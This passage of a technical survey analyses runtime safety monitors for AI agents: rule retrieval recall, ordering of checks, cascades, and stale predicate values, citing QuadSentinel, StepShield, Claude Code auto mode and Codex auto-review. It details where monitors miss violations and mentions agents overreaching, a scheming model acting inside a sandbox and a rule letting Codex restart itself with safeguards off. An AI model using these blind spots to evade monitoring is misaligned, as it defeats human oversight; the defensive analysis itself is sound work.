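The email example satisfies that assumption, since similarity and probability both rank the predicates A, B, C, D. Ranking by similarity still loses more than half of the available value, and the weights account for all of that loss. If every weight were 1 and the costs were unchanged, A and B would be the best choice. If the monitor used the true weights but treated all costs as equal, it would choose C first, and then only D would still fit.

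Assuming that every check takes the same computing time is reasonable for QuadSentinel, because it evaluates its predicates in one call and each adds only a line to the prompt. The assumption would be badly wrong for a monitor that runs some checks as code and others with models. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents decide whether to grant requests for access to data and devices, and it also implements the same policies as ordinary code. On one request, the code took 0.0007 seconds and the agents took 45.67 seconds, about 65,000 times as long. The agents ran without a graphics processor, which exaggerates the difference, but the code would still be far faster if they had one.

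Equal weights are harder to defend, because few operators care as much about an email's tone as about leaking a customer's data. A builder could multiply each similarity score by the predicate's weight before ranking. In the example, this gives 4.00 for C, 1.75 for D, 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, so the monitor would select C and D without estimating probabilities. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. Whoever writes a message can also influence a ranking computed from its text.

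### How often the search finds the right rule

Similarity search can help only if it finds the rule that applies. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) measured how often it does, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer-service requests with software tools. Before the agent acts, the correct decision is to allow the action, verify something first, or refuse. The benchmark identifies one rule that governs this decision. The search had to find that rule in a list of all the statements that the benchmark's tasks use, 122 for an airline and 51 for a shop. Some of these statements are rules and others are facts about a particular booking.

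The measure is *recall at 5*, the share of decisions for which the governing rule is among the top five results. This is different from a monitor's recall. Four standard search methods scored 0.18 to 0.24 for the airline and 0.55 to 0.60 for the shop. Random choice would score about 0.04 and 0.10, respectively.

More elaborate methods helped little. The table compares three of them with the best result from the standard four.

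| Search method | Airline, top 5 | Airline, top 10 | Shop, top 5 | Shop, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four standard methods | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Expanded query, hybrid search | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Hybrid search, then a second model reranks the top 20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Find the right section, then the rule | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Searching by section did worst because choosing the wrong section excludes the right rule from every later step. A builder who sorts rules into categories to speed up the search takes the same risk.

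The gap between the airline and the shop is probably mostly due to the different lengths of their rule lists. With the same kind of query, the governing rule typically ranked about a tenth of the way down both lists, which is around 12th out of 122 but 5th out of 51. If k stays fixed, the top k rules will therefore include the governing rule less often as the library grows, even if the search is equally good. The theorem about how much computation QuadSentinel needs doesn't account for this.

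The shop's list is almost the same size as QuadSentinel's library, and both searches return five results. If similarity search alone worked as well on predicates as it does on the benchmark's statements, it would miss the governing predicate at about four steps in ten. This is only a rough estimate, because the statements include facts as well as rules, and Yang and colleagues used a different embedding model. They don't report how often their search finds the right predicate.

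Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein also broke down the airline results by the correct decision. For this breakdown, they used one search method and a shorter query with only the customer's request and the evidence so far, so the figures don't exactly match those above.

| Correct decision | Cases | Recall at 5 | Median rank out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 24 | 0.00 | 40 |
| Verify | 43 | 0.05 | 48 |
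| Refuse | 18 | 0.50 | 7 |

The search did best at finding rules that call for a refusal, possibly because prohibitions have more distinctive wording. These are the most useful rules to find, since missing a rule that permits an action does no harm if the monitor allows actions by default. But the search still missed half of them and nearly all the rules that call for verification, and looking at ten results instead of five found no more of either. The figure of 0.50 for refusals is also very uncertain because there were only 18 of them.

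### A classifier can use the wrong rule

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein tested a guard that relied on the search and found that it did not perform badly, although these results suggest it would. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to choose between the three decisions. It read a summary of about 185 tokens containing the customer's request, the evidence so far, the governing rule and the type of action. In the test, they changed only the rule. They scored the results with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions, and repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

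| Text in place of the rule | Macro-F1, 3 billion | Macro-F1, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.604 | 0.467 |
| Top result, MiniLM search | 0.580 | 0.450 |
| Top result, bge-large search | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| Random other statement | 0.315 | 0.334 |
| Nothing | 0.206 | 0.285 |

MiniLM and bge-large are two embedding models. The top result was the correct rule in only 7% of cases, but the smaller classifier did almost as well when given the top result as when given the correct rule, and far better than when given a random statement.

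An earlier test with a simpler classifier had suggested the opposite. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein gave that classifier the correct rule in some cases and the top search result in the rest. The summary was reliably better than the raw transcript only when the classifier had the correct rule in at least three-quarters of the cases. None of the searches found the correct rule nearly that often with five results.

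The experiment is too small to show that the retrieved text is as good as the correct rule. The difference for the 3-billion-parameter model was 0.024, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.233 to a gain of 0.207. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein decided beforehand to treat a loss of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the interval includes much larger losses. It is so wide because the 85 test cases come from only 15 tasks. The result also depended on the training. Classifiers with too little training lost up to 0.16 when given the retrieved text, and the one with the most aggressive training lost 0.15.

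Even with the correct rule, more than half of the smaller classifier's refusals were wrong, though it refused every action it should have. A classifier that made better use of the correct rule might lose more accuracy without it.

The wrong text helped the classifier for reasons that are not entirely clear. One person reviewed the 79 results that didn't match the governing rule and judged 59 inapplicable as rules, 10 partly relevant and 10 sufficient for the decision. Many of the inapplicable ones were facts about a booking. They were much more similar to the case than random statements, so they may have worked as extra context. They were also about twice as long as the random ones, which could account for some of the difference.

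### A logical rule needs the exact predicate

A monitor that tests logical rules can't benefit from a search result that is related but wrong. Suppose the agent publishes a file containing an API key, and the search returns `personal_data` instead of `sensitive_info`. A classifier given a definition about private data might become more likely to refuse. But the rule against publishing secrets uses `sensitive_info`, not `personal_data`. The evaluator correctly finds that `personal_data` is false, but `sensitive_info` isn't checked and keeps its old value of false, so the monitor allows the call.

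QuadSentinel's final model call wouldn't catch this either. It reviews the step against a list of rules the monitor has found violated, and here the list is empty.

Rules with several predicates need even better recall. If the search finds each predicate 60% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds both predicates of a two-part rule 36% of the time. Recall at 5 is therefore the right measure for QuadSentinel's design, though it may be misleading for a classifier, as Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein argue. Their result supports a different kind of monitor, in which a model reads the retrieved rules and makes the decision itself.

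For a monitor with logical rules, the low recall is a strong reason to put every predicate that matters into a must-check set and use similarity search only for the rest. How the builder tests the search also matters. Roy and colleagues report much better results for Agentic-ZTA, which also retrieves its policies by similarity. They wrote seven queries for a set of seven rules, and the search ranked the correct rule first for six queries and second for the other.

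This test was far easier than the one on τ-bench. Picking three of seven rules at random would include the correct one 43% of the time. More importantly, each query described the condition in one of the rules, so the two texts were bound to be similar. An agent's actions don't come with such a description. The command `git push` shares no words with "the action makes something public", but the search still has to match them. Both studies used MiniLM embeddings, so the encoder is unlikely to explain the difference.

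Roy and colleagues conclude only that their search works when the query clearly describes the rule. A better test for a builder would use steps from real runs and count how often the search returns every predicate that the relevant rule needs. Having a model describe each action in plain words before the search might narrow the gap, but it would add another model call. The closest evidence comes from the τ-bench study, where expanded queries raised recall at 5 from 0.24 to 0.38 for the airline but lowered it from 0.60 to 0.47 for the shop.

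### Keeping near-duplicates from filling the list

Similarity search tends to return predicates that resemble each other as well as the step. When an agent publishes a file, the top five might be "contains an API key", "contains a password", "contains an access token", "contains a private key" and "contains login details", which leaves no room for a check for medical records. Each of the five looks valuable on its own, but after the first two, the others are unlikely to change the decision. The objective overstates their value because it adds up the probabilities as if the checks were unrelated.

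*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) limits this with a cap. Its system learns security policies from an agent's past failures and adds the relevant ones to the agent's own instructions. It therefore has the same selection problem as a monitor, though it isn't one. The policies are stored in a tree, in which a general policy is the parent of more specific ones, and policies with the same parent form a family.

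For each user request, the system ranks the policies by similarity and picks the top three, skipping any policy whose family already has two. It then adds the nearest general policy above each one. These general policies may cover variants of an attack that the specific ones miss. In a monitor with room for five checks, a cap of two per family would guarantee that the checks come from at least three families.

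There is little evidence for the cap itself. Le and colleagues tested their system with and without the tree against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that keeps revising its prompts based on the agent's answers. The tree reduced the attack's success rate from 28.1% to 17.8%. But organising the policies into a tree also merged duplicates and created the general policies, so the comparison can't show how much the cap contributed.

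Merging duplicates in advance, as ShieldAgent does, is cleaner for a monitor, because five predicates about credentials can usually become one. A cap is useful for predicates that overlap without being equivalent. But the predicates of one logical rule often concern the same subject and may belong to the same family. If a rule needs three predicates from one family, a cap of two prevents the search from ever returning all three, so the builder should apply the cap to rules instead of predicates.

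## Ordering the checks and stopping early

A monitor may not need to evaluate every predicate it has chosen to check at a step. If a rule fires only when several predicates are true, one false predicate is enough to show that the rule doesn't fire, so the amount of computation depends on which predicate the monitor evaluates first. A cascade saves computation differently, by running a check that uses little compute on every step and a check that uses more on only some steps.

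### The cheapest order for one rule

Suppose an action breaks a rule only if n predicates are all true, and the monitor evaluates them one at a time until it finds a false one. Let cᵢ be the cost of evaluating predicate i and fᵢ the probability that it is false, and assume that the predicates are independent. The monitor always pays for the first predicate, pays for the second only if the first is true, and so on. The expected cost is

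c₁ + (1 − f₁)c₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)c₃ + …

To find the best order, take two neighbouring predicates, i and j, and swap them. The swap doesn't affect the cost of the predicates before them. It doesn't affect the later ones either, because the monitor reaches those only if i and j are both true, whichever came first. Once the monitor has reached the pair, evaluating i first costs cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ)cⱼ on average, and evaluating j first costs cⱼ + (1 − fⱼ)cᵢ. The first amount is smaller exactly when

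cᵢ / fᵢ < cⱼ / fⱼ.

Swapping any two neighbouring checks that are in the wrong order by this test lowers the expected cost. The expected cost is therefore lowest when the checks run in increasing order of their cost divided by their probability of being false.

For example, suppose predicate A takes 1 unit of work to evaluate and is true half the time, while predicate B takes 10 units and is true 5% of the time. Evaluating A first takes 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 units on average, and evaluating B first takes 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 10.05. Starting with A is better even though B is much more likely to clear the action, because B takes ten times as much work. The ratio of work to the probability of being false is 2 for A and about 10.5 for B.

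If any one of several predicates is enough to break a rule, a true predicate decides the result instead, so the monitor should divide each predicate's cost by its probability of being true.

In the running example, `publish_content` comes first because code can evaluate it, and a model judges `sensitive_info` only at steps that publish something. As with the must-check sets, the monitor must also evaluate `sensitive_info` when the agent reads a file, because a later step may depend on its value.

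Whether predicates are independent can affect the best order when there are three, but not when there are two, because the calculation for two uses only each one's own probability. Suppose that A, B and C are each false half the time, that A and B each take 1 unit of work to evaluate, and that C takes 2. If they are independent, the ratios give the order A, B, C, which takes 2.00 units on average. But suppose A is "contains a password" and B is "contains login details", and they are always both true or both false. Evaluating B after A then never clears an action, and the same order takes 2.50 units on average. The order A, C, B takes 2.25, and leaving out B reduces the average to 2.00.

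### Model-judged filters in databases

Some databases now let a query put questions to a language model, so they face a version of this problem. A query might ask for every document that is a research paper and discusses database optimisation, which takes up to two model calls per document. *iPDB* (2026) describes a system that runs ordinary filters first, so that fewer rows reach the model. The model-judged filters must still be put in order. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) credits Krishnamurthy, Boral and Zaniolo with the ordering theorem for filters joined only by "and" with unequal costs, and extends it to any combination of "and" and "or".

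The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known, but in practice a system has to estimate them. Two earlier systems estimate them from a sample. Palimpzest runs the filters on 5% of the rows to estimate how often rows pass each one, then uses one order for all rows, while Quest chooses an order for each row. *Larch* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) predicts the probabilities separately for each document. A small neural network takes embeddings of the document and the question and estimates how likely the document is to pass. A second program then computes the cheapest order from these estimates. The network learns from every answer the language model returns, and it trains while the system is waiting for the language model, so training adds no delay.

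This used 6% to 30% fewer tokens in total than Palimpzest and Quest. Zhao and colleagues also built a version that learned the whole ordering policy by trial and error and didn't assume independence. It also beat the older systems, but did worse than the version with separate probability estimates. They conclude that estimating the probabilities is harder than planning the order. A monitor's builder can get rough estimates by counting how often each predicate was false for each kind of tool call. These counts have to come from the logs of many runs, because one run is too short to learn from.

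Their data are also relevant to QuadSentinel, which ranks predicates by similarity. When the question was whether a government document reports on military activities, documents more similar to the question were generally more likely to get a "yes". But the most similar documents all got a "no". Embeddings capture shared topics, and a document can be about a topic without meeting the condition.

### When the order saves little

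A false predicate clears an action under one rule, but the monitor must clear the action under every other rule it has selected before allowing it. The monitor can deny an action as soon as one rule fires, at least if no exception or stronger referee can overturn the result. Stopping at the first rule that fires saves work only on denied actions, which are rare.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report on a snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. A reviewing model examined 720 of them and denied 7. If each review had consisted of five separate checks, there would have been 3,600 checks in all. If the first check had caught the problem in all seven denied actions, stopping there would have saved 28 checks, less than 1%. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*,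 report that the reviewer in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. With five checks per review, stopping early there would save about 3% of the checks at most.

Stopping at the first denial can also create work, because the agent learns of only one problem at a time and its second attempt may be denied under another rule.

Order also matters much less when one model call judges several predicates together. Under the earlier assumptions of 2,000 tokens for the interaction and 20 for each predicate, one call with five predicates has an input of 2,100 tokens, while a call with a single predicate has 2,020 because it repeats the whole interaction. Separate calls therefore use less input only if the first one decides the result more than 96% of the time. Providers often charge less for input that a model has just processed, which narrows the cost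 difference, but each extra call still adds a delay. It is sensible to run the code predicates first, in order of their ratios, and put any remaining predicates into one model call.

### Cascades and the errors of the first stage

Reordering the checks doesn't change any verdict, as long as each evaluator gives the same answer no matter when the monitor calls it. A cascade can change verdicts, because when its first stage is confident, it accepts that stage's answer and skips the later stage, which uses more compute and might have corrected a mistake.

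If the first stage costs c₁ per step, the second costs c₂, and a share α of steps goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + αc₂.

Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cascade saves a share of 1 − α − c₁/c₂.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) applies early stopping to a monitor for coding agents. The first stage matches each step against 847 text patterns and gives it a confidence score. Steps scoring 0.80 or more count as unsafe, and those scoring 0.40 or less count as safe. GPT-4.1-mini judges the steps in between. On the paper's test set, the patterns settled 74.2% of steps, which reduced the cost of checking 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08.

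The claimed saving of 74.2% assumes the first stage's cost, c₁, is zero. That is close enough for text patterns, which processed 216 complete runs in under three seconds, but it would be wrong for a cascade that starts with a small model. If the first stage cost a tenth as much as the second, the saving would fall to 64.2%.

The calculation also leaves out the effect on accuracy. The table shows results on 108 runs in which an agent did something harmful and 108 matching runs in which it didn't.

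| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged within three steps of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 93 | 84 | 23% of those caught |
| Model alone | 103 | 6 | 89% of those caught |
| Cascade | 82 | 48 | 40% of those caught |

The cascade caught fewer harmful runs than either of its stages did alone. It misses a harmful step if the patterns clear the step with confidence, or if they give an uncertain result and the model then clears it. Many of the cascade's 82 catches were also luck, because the patterns tend to raise an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong. Only about 33 of the cascade's alarms came at the violation or within the next three steps, compared with 92 of the model's.

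The runs average 12.7 steps, so the cascade saves about 0.3 cents per run. But it misses 21 more of the 108 harmful runs and falsely flags 42 more of the harmless ones. In almost any office, the time an employee spends reading one false alarm would cost more than the cascade saves on a run.

How badly this cascade performs depends heavily on the test data. Felicia and colleagues also tested the monitors on a larger set of 1,278 runs, built from the same incident templates used to develop the patterns. On that set, the false positive rate was 18.6% for the patterns, 25.8% for the cascade and 36.4% for the model, reversing the ranking from the smaller set. They consider the smaller set the fairer test because its templates were not used to develop the patterns. That seems right, but it means that a builder who tests a cascade on cases like those used to develop its patterns could easily conclude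 that the patterns are better than the model.

### Predicting when the second stage will help

StepShield's cascade sends a step to the model when the first stage is unsure. This is a common choice, but uncertainty doesn't show whether the second stage would do any better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train a separate predictor for that purpose. Their method has four parts:

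1. A *safety probe* scores every input from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). It is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. If the monitored model has already computed them, the probe costs almost nothing.
2. An *expert*, which is a much larger language model, can score the same input.
3. A second probe predicts the *delegation value*, which is the probability the expert gives to the correct answer minus the probability the safety probe gives to it. Computing this value requires the correct answer, so the researchers compute it on labelled examples and train the second probe to predict it for new inputs.
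4. If the predicted value exceeds a threshold, the monitor calls the expert and uses its score instead of the safety probe's.

Two of their cases show how delegation value differs from uncertainty. A radiologist's note about a wrist contained nothing urgent, and the safety probe correctly gave it a score of 0.051. The expert scored it close to 1, so the delegation value was −0.95. A cascade guided by uncertainty would have called the expert and replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the other case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The safety probe classified the request as harmless with high confidence, so the same cascade wouldn't have called the expert, which correctly flagged the request as harmful.

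A statistical procedure sets the threshold. Suppose the operator wants to call the expert on at most 30% of inputs. The researchers start with 100 candidate thresholds and, on one labelled sample, discard any for which another candidate is more accurate and leads to fewer expert calls. On a second sample, they test the remaining thresholds in turn, starting with the one that leads to the fewest calls. A threshold passes if its observed rate of calls is low enough to rule out a true rate above 30%, and testing stops at the first failure. Of the thresholds that passed, they choose the one that was most accurate on the first sample. With a probability of at least 90%, its true rate of calls is no higher than 30%. The procedure can instead guarantee a level of accuracy while using as few expert calls as it can.

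Pona and colleagues tested this on four datasets: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and interactions with software tools. The task was to recognise high-stakes inputs, which made up half of each dataset. With a budget of 35%, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the uncertainty rule. When they replaced the expert with a model that was worse than the safety probe, the advantage grew to 6.6 points. The method called this weaker model on only about 35% of inputs, even when the budget allowed 80%, because more calls would have made the results worse.

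The gains weren't equal across the datasets. The next table gives the results with the strong expert and a budget of 20%.

| Dataset | Share sent to expert, by value | Share sent, by uncertainty | Mean value of a call, by value | Mean value, by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online harm | 31.8% | 11.4% | 0.470 | 0.485 |
| Clinical notes | 8.0% | 14.5% | 0.381 | 0.122 |
| Doctor and patient | 31.5% | 11.3% | 0.253 | 0.334 |
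| Tool use | 7.5% | 35.3% | 0.302 | 0.163 |

Tool use is the dataset closest to an agent's work. On it, the value-based method gained more per expert call than the uncertainty rule but made so few calls that its total gain was smaller. Multiplying the share of inputs sent to the expert by the mean value per call gives about 2.3 per 100 inputs, against 5.8 for the uncertainty rule. The uncertainty rule averages the two scores instead of replacing one with the other, which halves its gain to 2.9. It also used almost five times as many expert calls on these inputs. The shared budget went mainly to the two datasets where the second probe predicted larger gains, which helps the total across datasets but does little for an operator whose agent only uses tools.

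The guarantees held in testing. Over 500 random divisions of the data, the rate of expert calls exceeded a 30% limit in 3% of trials. When the researchers instead required an accuracy of at least 80%, the method returned a threshold that fell short in 5.6% of trials. Picking a threshold that looked accurate enough on the sample failed in 43.6%. But in a third of the trials, the method couldn't certify any threshold and returned nothing. When it returned one, it called the expert on 45% of inputs on average, compared with 21% for the simpler method.

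These guarantees assume that the labelled examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same source. An agent's steps violate this assumption because each one depends on the last, and a blocked agent tries something else. The budget guarantee also covers only the average rate of calls, so a single difficult run could still send every step to the expert. Accuracy is the wrong target when unsafe actions are rare. In the Codex snapshot, approving all 720 reviewed actions would have agreed with the reviewer 99% of the time. A monitor's builder should instead limit the rate of missed unsafe actions. The method permits this, but it requires many labelled unsafe examples.

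### Unfamiliar kinds of attack

The assumption that future inputs resemble past ones matters most for safety, because attackers look for inputs that the builder didn't anticipate. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured what happens when this assumption fails for safety routers, which read a request and choose which of several language models should answer it. Routers differ from monitors, but they also depend on a learned prediction, in this case of which model will do better on a given input.

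One of their tests used 393 harmful requests and the answers of 44 models. They trained a predictor to estimate from a request's text whether a given model would give a harmful answer. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.50. The predictor scored 0.86 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, and 0.65 when they held out whole categories for the test.

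With held-out categories, the tuned router gave every request to the same model in 82% to 91% of the comparisons, and this was the model a builder would have picked from the training data without a router. With familiar categories, it varied its choice and beat the best single model on average.

Calibrate-Then-Delegate trained its second probe, calibrated its threshold and measured its results on examples from the same four datasets, so in that respect its test was easier than one on new kinds of attack. *False Floors* gives a reason to expect that the advantage of delegation values would shrink on new attacks, but it doesn't test that method, so it can't show that they fail there. A builder can check by leaving one kind of attack out of both training and calibration, then testing on it.

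Researchers often compare a router with the best single model. Some identify that model from the test results, which nobody could do in advance, and the main result of *False Floors* is that this makes the single model look too good. Its share of requests that got harmful answers looked 0.003 to 0.030 lower with familiar categories and 0.045 to 0.113 lower with held-out categories. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On three of seven datasets, the effect met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had registered in advance, and on this dataset it shrank by about three-quarters when they removed the copyright requests.

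They also examined 96 cascades in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one sometimes takes over. Only 16 were safer than the best alternative at the same planned budget, and by less than half a percentage point. Thirteen of those 16 were still as useful to the user, and in 12 of the 13 the saving came from the cheap model rather than from choosing when to escalate. Anyone building a monitor should therefore compare a cascade with each of its stages alone. That comparison favours the expensive stage in StepShield, but it may favour the cheap one in other cases.

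### Staged checks in coding agents

Three developers of widely used coding agents say that code or a sandbox (an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach) handles most actions in their products, and a model judges the rest.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the most detailed arrangement. Claude Code first allows a fixed list of read-only tools, such as those for reading and searching files, along with any actions the user's settings permit. It then allows edits to files inside the project, since the user can review and undo them. A model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests, against more than twenty blocking rules in a single prompt. The model is first told to answer only yes or no, and to block when in doubt. If its answer is to block, it judges the same input again, this time writing out its reasoning. Only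 the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first pass.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

This cascade avoids StepShield's worst problem because the quick first stage can't block anything by itself. The reasoning stage removed 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the quick answer had caught. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions, reasoning would prevent about 810 wrong blocks and let through one more dangerous action. The estimate for dangerous actions is uncertain because it is based on only 52 real cases.

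In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. More reasoning gives a model more chances to make this mistake, so a stage that reasons more isn't always stricter.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the classifier with human approval. The company had a vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers and slip one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate exercise, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such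 as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Ordinary code can look up most such facts. For a command like `git push`, knowing that the destination is public nearly settles `publish_content` before the model starts.

OpenAI's first stage is the sandbox. In the Codex snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside it and ran without review. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, but this figure doesn't cover actions inside the sandbox, where Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model could do harm. The possible harm depends on which files the sandbox contains and whether it has network access.

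Cursor also starts with lists of permitted commands and a sandbox. Its reviewer is a small model that can open files before it decides, because a command such as `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. Gomes and McPeak expected models with less reasoning to be faster, but some were slower. When a model had trouble interpreting the policy or the action, it used more time and tokens and gave a worse answer. A builder who orders checks by time and token use should therefore measure both on real steps instead of inferring them from model size.

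Users can undo all of this with one line in a settings file. By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that permits any command beginning with the name of an interpreter such as `python`, and another 5% permitted every shell command. Such a rule acts as a first check that takes almost no compute and approves almost anything, since a Python command can run any code. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores these rules, so the commands still reach the classifier. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's own staff, including one that always allowed Codex to run a command that starts another copy of itself with its safeguards switched off.

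## Handling values that were not re-checked

With a budget of five predicates out of 50, the monitor leaves about 45 unevaluated at each step, and its rules may depend on any of them. For each unevaluated predicate, many monitors use its last known truth value, called a *carried-over value*. A carried-over value that is no longer correct is a *stale value*.

### Stale values cause misses and false alarms

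QuadSentinel stores the set of predicates it has found to be true. At each step it updates only the selected predicates and assumes the others are unchanged. Yang and colleagues also make a *closed-world assumption*, which means that any predicate outside the set counts as false. The set therefore doesn't distinguish a predicate the monitor has never evaluated from one it has found false.

In the running example, suppose the monitor doesn't select `sensitive_info` when the agent opens the file with the API key at step 3. If the value is still false at step 9, the monitor allows the leak. Now suppose the monitor did find the key, but the agent replaced it with a placeholder at step 5 and the monitor didn't re-check the predicate. Publishing is now harmless, but the stored value is still true, so the monitor raises a false alarm. The errors are reversed for a predicate that makes an action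 permissible, such as `consent_given`, because a stale true hides a violation after a customer withdraws consent, and a stale false blocks an action the customer has approved.

A denial can also leave a stale value. QuadSentinel's published algorithm keeps the updated predicates whether it allows or denies the step. After it denies a call to `publish`, `publish_content` is still true although nothing became public. Until the monitor evaluates that predicate again, just opening a file that contains a password formally violates the rule.

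*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps its stored state current. Before each tool call, it computes the state the call would produce and tests the policy on that state. If the policy blocks the call, the monitor discards the new state. Otherwise, it runs the call and stores the new state. This works as long as the monitor can predict what each call does, which is hard for a shell command.

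### How long a wrong value lasts

Suppose the monitor selects `sensitive_info` with a probability of 0.1 at each step, as it would if it picked five of 50 predicates at random. Let w be the mean number of steps between the step at which the predicate becomes true and the step at which the monitor evaluates it. With a probability of 0.1, the monitor evaluates it immediately and the wait is zero. Otherwise one step passes and the expected remaining wait is again w, so

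w = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (1 + w),

which gives w = 9. On average, the monitor would discover the key at step 12, three steps after the agent published it.

To have missed the key entirely by step 9, the monitor must have skipped the predicate at all seven steps from 3 to 9. The probability of that is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so the chance that it evaluated the predicate at least once is

1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52.

The monitor finds the key in time in about half of runs. The mean wait is longer than the run because a few very long waits raise it.

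This calculation treats each selection as independent, which is too optimistic for similarity search. Similar steps get similar rankings, so a predicate that narrowly misses the top five once will probably miss it again. If the probability of selection is 0.2 per step in half of the runs and zero in the others, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of an evaluation by step 9 falls to 0.40.

Both figures apply to top-k selection alone. A must-check set for `publish` forces an evaluation at step 9, so the delay matters most for actions that the dependency graph doesn't cover, such as `git push`.

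### Lasting facts and passing events

The figure of 0.52 assumes that the monitor could still find the key at step 7 if it checked then. This is true if the key is in a file that the monitor can open. But if the key appeared only in the output of a command at step 3, and the monitor can read only the current step, it can find the key only by evaluating the predicate at step 3. The chance that it does so is 0.1.

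*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks of devices that report events to a central verifier. An event is *missing* while the verifier doesn't have it, and *lost* if it never arrives. When a check on a lasting fact is skipped, the evidence is only missing, because the fact can still be checked later, but when a check on a passing event is skipped, the evidence is lost.

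QuadSentinel's prompts can cause the monitor to miss a lasting fact that appeared before it first checked the relevant predicate. The model that tracks predicates receives a list of recent observations and a note that only the latest is new. This makes sense for a predicate that the monitor evaluates at every step, because the model has already considered the older observations. But if the monitor first selects `sensitive_info` at step 6, the model has not yet considered the observation from step 3 for that predicate. A model that follows the prompt closely may leave the value false even though the key from step 3 is in its input.

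The prompt requires clear evidence to change a value, which also weakens the must-check set. If a call to `publish` doesn't show whether the files contain a key, the old value stays even if it is out of date.

The referee, which reviews possible violations, also works from recent observations. If a listed policy depends on earlier information, the referee's prompt includes the instruction "you should believe the prior information supports this violation". Without it, the referee might dismiss a real key that the monitor found several steps ago. But the instruction also applies to stale values, so if the agent removed the key at step 5 and the monitor missed the change, the referee has to assume the key is still there. The instruction doesn't help when a value is wrongly left at false, because the rule then isn't on the referee's list.

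One fix is to record the step at which the monitor last evaluated each predicate and present everything since then as new. At 2,000 tokens per step, catching up on nine steps takes 18,000 tokens. If the monitor already makes one model call per step for its other predicates, adding `sensitive_info` to each of the nine calls takes only 180 tokens. Catching up makes more sense for a monitor that uses a separate call for each predicate, because one long call replaces nine short ones.

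The monitor can also record a passing event as a lasting fact when it happens. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine whose stored state includes a sensitivity label for the data in the agent's context. A builder can ask whether any sequence of allowed actions could bring secret data into the context, and the engine looks for either a proof that none can or a counterexample. The proof covers the engine's abstract model of the actions, so it depends on correct labels.

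Once the monitor has seen the agent read a secret, no later event can make "the agent has read a secret" false. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* calls properties like this *monotone-witness*. But late evidence can overturn "the agent has not read a secret", so the monitor can keep only the positive finding for the whole run. A rule that uses this permanent record causes more false alarms, because it blocks every later publication, including those unrelated to the secret.

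### Marking a value as unknown

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) gives an example of the problem with a monitor treating missing information as false. A simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste and must not return to base unless it has detected gamma radiation. When the rover returns with no entry for gamma radiation in the record, a standard monitor reports a violation, but returning might have been correct if the radiation sensor had failed.

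One method replaces each statement with two. The monitor records the first when the original statement is true and the second when it is false. If it has recorded neither, the value is unknown. The monitor can then apply its rules using true, false and unknown. "False and unknown" is false, because the unknown part can't change the result, while "true and unknown" is unknown. An unknown `sensitive_info` therefore doesn't affect the verdict at a step that publishes nothing, but at step 9 it makes the verdict unknown.

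How the monitor handles an unknown value depends on how it combines verdicts, but every option has a drawback. It can run another evaluation, interrupt a person or block an action that may be safe. There can also be many unknown values. If the monitor picks five of 50 predicates at random at each step, about 19 will still be unevaluated after nine steps.

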